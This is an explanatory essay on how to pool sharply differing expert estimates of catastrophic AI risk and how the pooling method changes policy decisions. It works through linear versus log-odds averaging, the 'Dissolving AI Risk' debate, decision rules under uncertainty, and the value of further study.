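| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
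| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5% | about 4% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements are about how things work or what will happen. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, are a typical example. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a failure in another system. LeCun also expects countermeasures to appear, as they have for earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy argues that an existential failure would leave no chance to try again.

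The small share of factual disputes counts against the idea that the two sides simply have different evidence about today's AI. But the method can't distinguish different priors from different reasoning. Guests don't state their priors, so a difference in priors would appear in the transcript as a difference in forecasts. Koçak and colleagues also point out that the reasoning people give may not be what led them to their opinion. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this tested only the extraction, not how the models classified the disagreements.

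### What would settle it

If the two sides differed because of evidence they could put into words, eight weeks of reading and talking should have closed much of the gap. But some evidence is hard to put into words. A researcher who has spent years training AI models may have a sense of how they fail, and a superforecaster may have a sense of how often alarming predictions turn out to be wrong. To test whether this explains the gap, each side would have to gain some of the other's experience. The sceptics could spend several months running safety tests on new models, while the concerned participants made hundreds of ordinary forecasts and saw their scores. If the gap then shrank, this kind of evidence would have been an important cause of the disagreement, and combining the figures would make good sense.

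If the two groups have different priors, their estimates should differ on other subjects too. Researchers could test this by asking both groups about unprecedented events unrelated to AI, on which neither has special knowledge. If the concerned participants gave higher figures there too, much of the AI gap would come from priors. The correlation across risks in the tournament is some evidence for this, but people worried about AI often study nuclear weapons and engineered diseases as well. If priors do explain much of the gap, a listener would do better to choose a prior openly than to average two of them.

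Differences in reasoning are easier to check against results. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to know whether the concerned group also trusts arguments with many steps in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments make better or worse forecasts. Researchers could find out within a few years by testing forecasters on questions where a long argument and a simple extrapolation give different answers. If one approach clearly did better, the people who rely on the other should revise their estimates toward it, since averaging the two would be less accurate than using the better one alone.

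Disagreement about how AI will behave once it surpasses people is harder to resolve early. The institute leaves open how far to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 even if that group proves right about 2030. The clearest test would come in the years after AI overtakes people at most cognitive work. The sceptics expect humans to stay in charge for centuries after that, while the concerned group expects humans to lose control within decades.

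## How the choice of method changes a decision

The sceptics and the concerned group may not find out who was right for decades, and governments have to set budgets before then. Suppose the catastrophe in A's and B's forecasts would destroy everything at stake, worth 100 units, and a precaution costing 15 units would remove the risk entirely. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 15%. A's 1% and B's 50% fall on either side of that threshold, so the decision depends on how the government combines them. With the linear pool's 25.5%, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 25.5 units, a net gain of 10.5. With the logarithmic pool's 9.1%, it costs 5.9 units more than the expected loss it prevents. Extremising the logarithmic pool to 3.1% increases that net loss to 11.9 units.

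The choice of pool makes no difference if the precaution costs less than 3.1 units, when it is worth buying under all three figures, or more than 25.5, when it is worth buying under none. Even A would pay for it below 1 unit, and even B would refuse above 50. All these limits would halve if the precaution removed only half the probability of a catastrophe.

### What the combined figure is for

Most tests of pooling rules grade forecasts with the Brier or log score. Toby Ord doubts that the rule with the best scores is always best for making choices. In one of his examples, one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. Two experts put the probability of the event at 10% and 0.1%. Averaging their probabilities gives 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth 25.25. Averaging their log odds gives about 1%, which makes it worth about 5, so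 the certain 10 looks better.

Suppose the second expert says 0.0000001% instead. The averaged probability barely moves, but the averaged log odds fall so far that the gamble looks bad even with a prize 1,000 times larger. If the second expert says exactly zero, no prize is large enough. Ord thinks this is clearly wrong, because the first expert still says 10%. If there is an even chance that the first expert is right, a gamble with a prize of 500,000 is worth at least 25,000.

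*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar argument about which revisions should matter. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 0.01%. Averaged log odds change far more if the second expert moves to 0.0000001% than if the first moves to 3%. But someone deciding on a precaution should care more about the first expert's revision. With 100 units at stake, the move to 3% adds two units to the expected loss if the first expert is right, while the move to 0.0000001% removes at most a hundredth of a unit.

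Averaging probabilities can also mislead. In another of Ord's examples, two experts put the annual chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, and someone wants to know how long it will last. The average of the two rates, 5.05%, implies 19.8 years, while their geometric mean, 1%, implies 100 years. Ord prefers to work out the lifetime each expert's rate implies, which is 10 years for the first and 1,000 for the second, and then average those to get 505 years.

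The rate of 5.05% is correct for the first year if each expert is equally likely to be right, but it is too high for later years. If the institution survives for ten years, that is some evidence against the 10% rate, so its chance of failing in the following year drops to 2.7%. After twenty years, the chance is 1.2%.

A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggested averaging the quantity that matters, a rule of thumb that covers both examples. That quantity is years for the institution and the payoff for a single bet. Because the bet's payoff is proportional to the probability, averaging the payoffs is the same as averaging the probabilities.

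The distinction matters for AI as well, because most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. Suppose a safety programme would halve the odds of a catastrophe, whatever they are. It would lower A's probability from 1% to 0.5%, saving 0.5 units, and B's from 50% to 33%, saving 16.7 units. The average saving is 8.6 units, but halving the odds of the pooled 25.5% appears to save 10.9. At a price of 10 units, someone using the linear pool would therefore buy a programme that isn't worth buying if A and B are equally likely to be right. In such cases it is better to work out the savings under each probability and then combine them than to combine the probabilities first.

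Jaime Sevilla, who recommends averaging log odds, objects to choosing the pooling rule according to how the result will be used. In principle, a Bayesian turns the experts' reports into one probability for a catastrophe and uses it for both forecasts and bets. He is right about a single yes-or-no event. Ord's gamble suggests that averaging log odds approximates the Bayesian's answer poorly when one expert may be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that someone should believe 1% when forecasting and 5% when betting. The other examples need more than one number, and Ord would ideally carry the whole distribution of estimates into the calculation.

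If someone thinks the linear and logarithmic pools are equally likely to be the better approximation, the figure to act on is 17.3%, just enough to justify the 15-unit precaution. Adding the extremised pool as an equally likely third candidate lowers the figure to 12.6%, which is not enough.

### When one figure is extremely low

Ord also imagines two surveyors who inspect a holiday rental. One puts the chance that it collapses on any given night at 50%, and the other puts it at one in ten trillion. Averaging the log odds gives about one in three million. Ord would not sleep there, even though that risk seems low enough to be safe.

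Other forecasters replied that competent surveyors would almost never disagree this much, so either one of them knows something decisive, like a person who has already seen how a coin landed, or one has made a terrible mistake. One forecaster would put a lot of weight on the low figure if the surveyor who gave it would bet heavily at those odds. On this view, the size of the disagreement should change how much the listener trusts each surveyor, and a fixed average doesn't account for that.

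Ord answered that scientists often do state such figures. They calculate one in a trillion from a model and report it as the probability, without allowing for errors in the model. Suppose one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the chance of a collapse is the first surveyor's 50%. The overall chance of a collapse is then 0.05%, which is five billion times the second surveyor's figure and still too high to justify staying the night.

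Extreme disagreement is a good reason to reconsider how far to trust each expert, but whether to trust them more or less depends on where their figures came from. A's 1% is not extreme in this sense, because it leaves some room for an overlooked danger. The listener doesn't need exact weights to decide on the 15-unit precaution. Assuming either A or B is right, the precaution is worth taking if there is at least a 29% chance that it's B.

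### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

The choice of average also determined the headline result of a prize-winning essay. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%, assuming somebody builds human-level AI. Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. They gave probabilities for six steps, all of which have to occur for this kind of catastrophe:

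1. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
2. Systems that share human goals are much harder to build than attractive ones that don't.
3. Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task.
4. The AI gets the opportunity to do great damage.
5. It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe.

A computer then simulated 5,000 forecasts. For each one, it randomly picked one of the respondents' answers to each of the six steps and multiplied them. A single low answer makes the product small, and high answers can't offset it because none can exceed 100%. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more.

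Averaging the log odds of these forecasts gives 1.6%, and averaging their probabilities gives 9.7%. The first figure is a fairly typical simulated forecast. The second is the chance of a catastrophe if each simulated forecast is equally likely to be right. Under that assumption, the highest 5% of forecasts alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, so the overall chance can't be 1.6%. The choice between the two figures would determine whether to take a precaution costing 5 units.

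Bates took the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord on why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe contains ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but seeing none would not be surprising. Averaging probabilities is different, because if a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%.

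The essay won a $25,000 third prize. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. In the comments on the announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman called the 1.6% irrelevant and said the headline should have been 9.7%. Ted Sanders first thought the geometric mean was a sleight of hand that lowered the risk estimate without adding information. After rereading the essay, he accepted that it combined different people's answers, which is a more defensible use of averaged log odds.

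Sevilla, who joined the same discussion, thought the main fault was treating the six steps as independent, and that the averaging was a minor issue. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also think it will be hard to stop, but the simulation mixes that person's answer on one step with an optimist's answer on the next. Suppose there are two steps, and one person gives both 90% while another gives both 10%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives totals of 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers gives 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which average 25%. If the log odds are averaged instead, mixing lowers the result from 17% to 12.5%. Sevilla would have calculated each person's total first and then averaged the log odds of those totals.

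Bates admits that correlated steps are a serious weakness of the method. The same respondents gave an average of 23.2% when asked directly for the overall risk, which also suggests that mixing their answers lost information. A chain of six steps leaves out other routes to catastrophe, and including them would tend to raise the estimate.

Bates cares more about the spread of forecasts than about either average. If the risk is very low or very high, a policy designed for a moderate risk may suit neither case. This is a good reason to find out which case applies, even if the correct average is 9.7%.

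### Choosing with a set of probabilities

Someone who keeps the whole interval from 1% to 50% has no single figure to compare with the precaution's 15% threshold. They need another rule for choosing, and the available rules lead to different decisions.

A **worst-case rule** judges each option by the probability in the set that makes it look worst. Buying the precaution costs 15 units whatever the probability. Not buying it carries an expected loss of 50 units at a probability of 50%, the highest in the set, so the rule favours buying. It would favour buying at any price up to 50 units, so A's opinion has no influence. If the set extended to 70%, the top of B's own range, the rule would favour buying at any price up to 70 units.

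A more permissive rule allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the set. Buying is best above 15% and not buying is best below it, so **both options are permissible**. This reflects the disagreement accurately, but the government still has to choose. According to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, people may decline both sides of a bet because whoever offers it may know something they don't. That makes sense for gamblers, but it is a weaker reason to hesitate over a precaution, because no one is betting against the government, although a company selling the precaution could profit if the government misjudges the risk.

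**Minimax regret** compares each option with the one that would have been best if the probability were known. If the probability is 1%, buying means spending 15 units to avoid an expected loss of 1, a regret of 14. If it is 50%, not buying means an expected loss of 50 that could have been avoided by spending 15, a regret of 35. The rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, which here is buying.

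At a price of c units, these two regrets are c − 1 and 50 − c, which are equal when c is 25.5. For this precaution, minimax regret therefore gives the same answer as the linear pool at every price, but only because there are two experts with equal weight. If a thousand experts agreed with A and one with B, the linear pool would fall to about 1%, but minimax regret would still favour taking the precaution at any price up to 25.5 units.

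| Method | Highest price worth paying | At 15 units |
|---|---|---|
| A's figure alone | 1 | Don't buy |
| Logarithmic pool, extremised | 3.1 | Don't buy |
| Bayes' rule, if everyone started at 10% | 8.3 | Don't buy |
| Logarithmic pool | 9.1 | Don't buy |
| Linear pool | 25.5 | Buy |
| Minimax regret over 1–50% | 25.5 | Buy |
| Worst case over 1–50% | 50 | Buy |
| B's figure alone | 50 | Buy |
| Permissible options over 1–50% | Must buy below 1, must not above 50 | Either |

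### Waiting for better information

A government may also be able to find out more before deciding. Suppose a study could show for certain whether A's figure or B's is right, and the government considers them equally likely. Without the study, it buys the precaution and pays 15 units. With the study, it pays 15 only if B is right and accepts an expected loss of 1 if A is right. The average cost is then 8 units, so the study is worth 7.

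Someone who acts on the logarithmic pool's 9.1% would also want the study. That figure is equivalent to a 17% chance that B is right and an 83% chance that A is. Without the study, this person doesn't buy the precaution and expects to lose 9.1 units. The study lowers the expected loss to 3.3 units, a saving of 5.8. People who disagree about the precaution could therefore agree to fund a study costing 5 units. Sevilla would otherwise reduce forecasts to one number before deciding, but thinks it is important to keep track of their spread when someone can still gather information.

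However, the catastrophe might happen before the study is finished, and nobody could undo it. If the government would otherwise buy the precaution now, waiting is better only if less than about a third of the total risk comes before the results. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) expects the answers to come too late. If he is right, the government has to decide using today's estimates.

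Reversible precautions are also worth taking earlier than permanent ones. Suppose the government could recover 10 of the 15 units if the study later supported A, for example by lifting a temporary restriction. Taking the precaution first and reconsidering it after the study would then be better than waiting if more than about 11% of the risk came before the results.

No real study would settle the matter. The early warning event that A thinks 10% likely and B 60% likely would move the linear pool to 52% if it happened and 11% if it didn't. Only the second result would change the decision, because at 11% the precaution is no longer worth its cost. Knowing the outcome in advance would be worth about 2.5 units. A question that moved the pool by one percentage point either way would be worth nothing for this choice, because the precaution is worth buying at both 24.5% and 26.5%.

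Sceptical and concerned forecasters also want different evidence, so a government that wants both sides to accept the result may have to pay for more than one kind of research.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a small probability is enough to justify both research and precautions. Its threshold is a 1% chance that, within a decade, people develop technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. If that technology had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 0.5%, which justifies spending up to half a unit. That is an enormous amount when all of humanity is at stake, but too little for the 15-unit precaution.

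### An outsider deciding how much to care

In the autumn of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was giving up mathematical research for AI safety and founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He asked the mathematician Timothy Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers accepted, though he was neither an expert nor as worried as Tsimerman. He explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he didn't know how worried he should be, and that with so much at stake he wanted more people to think about it.

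He argues that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This doesn't require anyone to choose between A and B, provided that mathematicians can lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. That would be one five-hundredth of the risk on B's figure but a tenth of it on A's. If they could instead remove one five-hundredth of the risk whoever was right, the expected saving would be about eight million lives on B's figure and 160,000 on A's. Either saving would easily justify some of a mathematician's time.

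Gowers also explains why he had avoided the subject. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he would feel obliged to make a big effort to prevent it, and he wasn't sure he wanted that obligation. Information that helps a government choose can be unwelcome to a person who would have to change their life because of it. When he joined the panel, he decided to read up on the risk anyway and finished Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* within a day.

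Gowers remains too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk. He can still join a panel or read a book, but his uncertainty makes it harder to judge an international treaty to slow AI development. Tsimerman thinks such a treaty would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians could, especially in the short term. But it could also delay medical and economic benefits for everyone, and if that loss were anywhere near 15 units, Gowers would have to decide how far to trust A and B.
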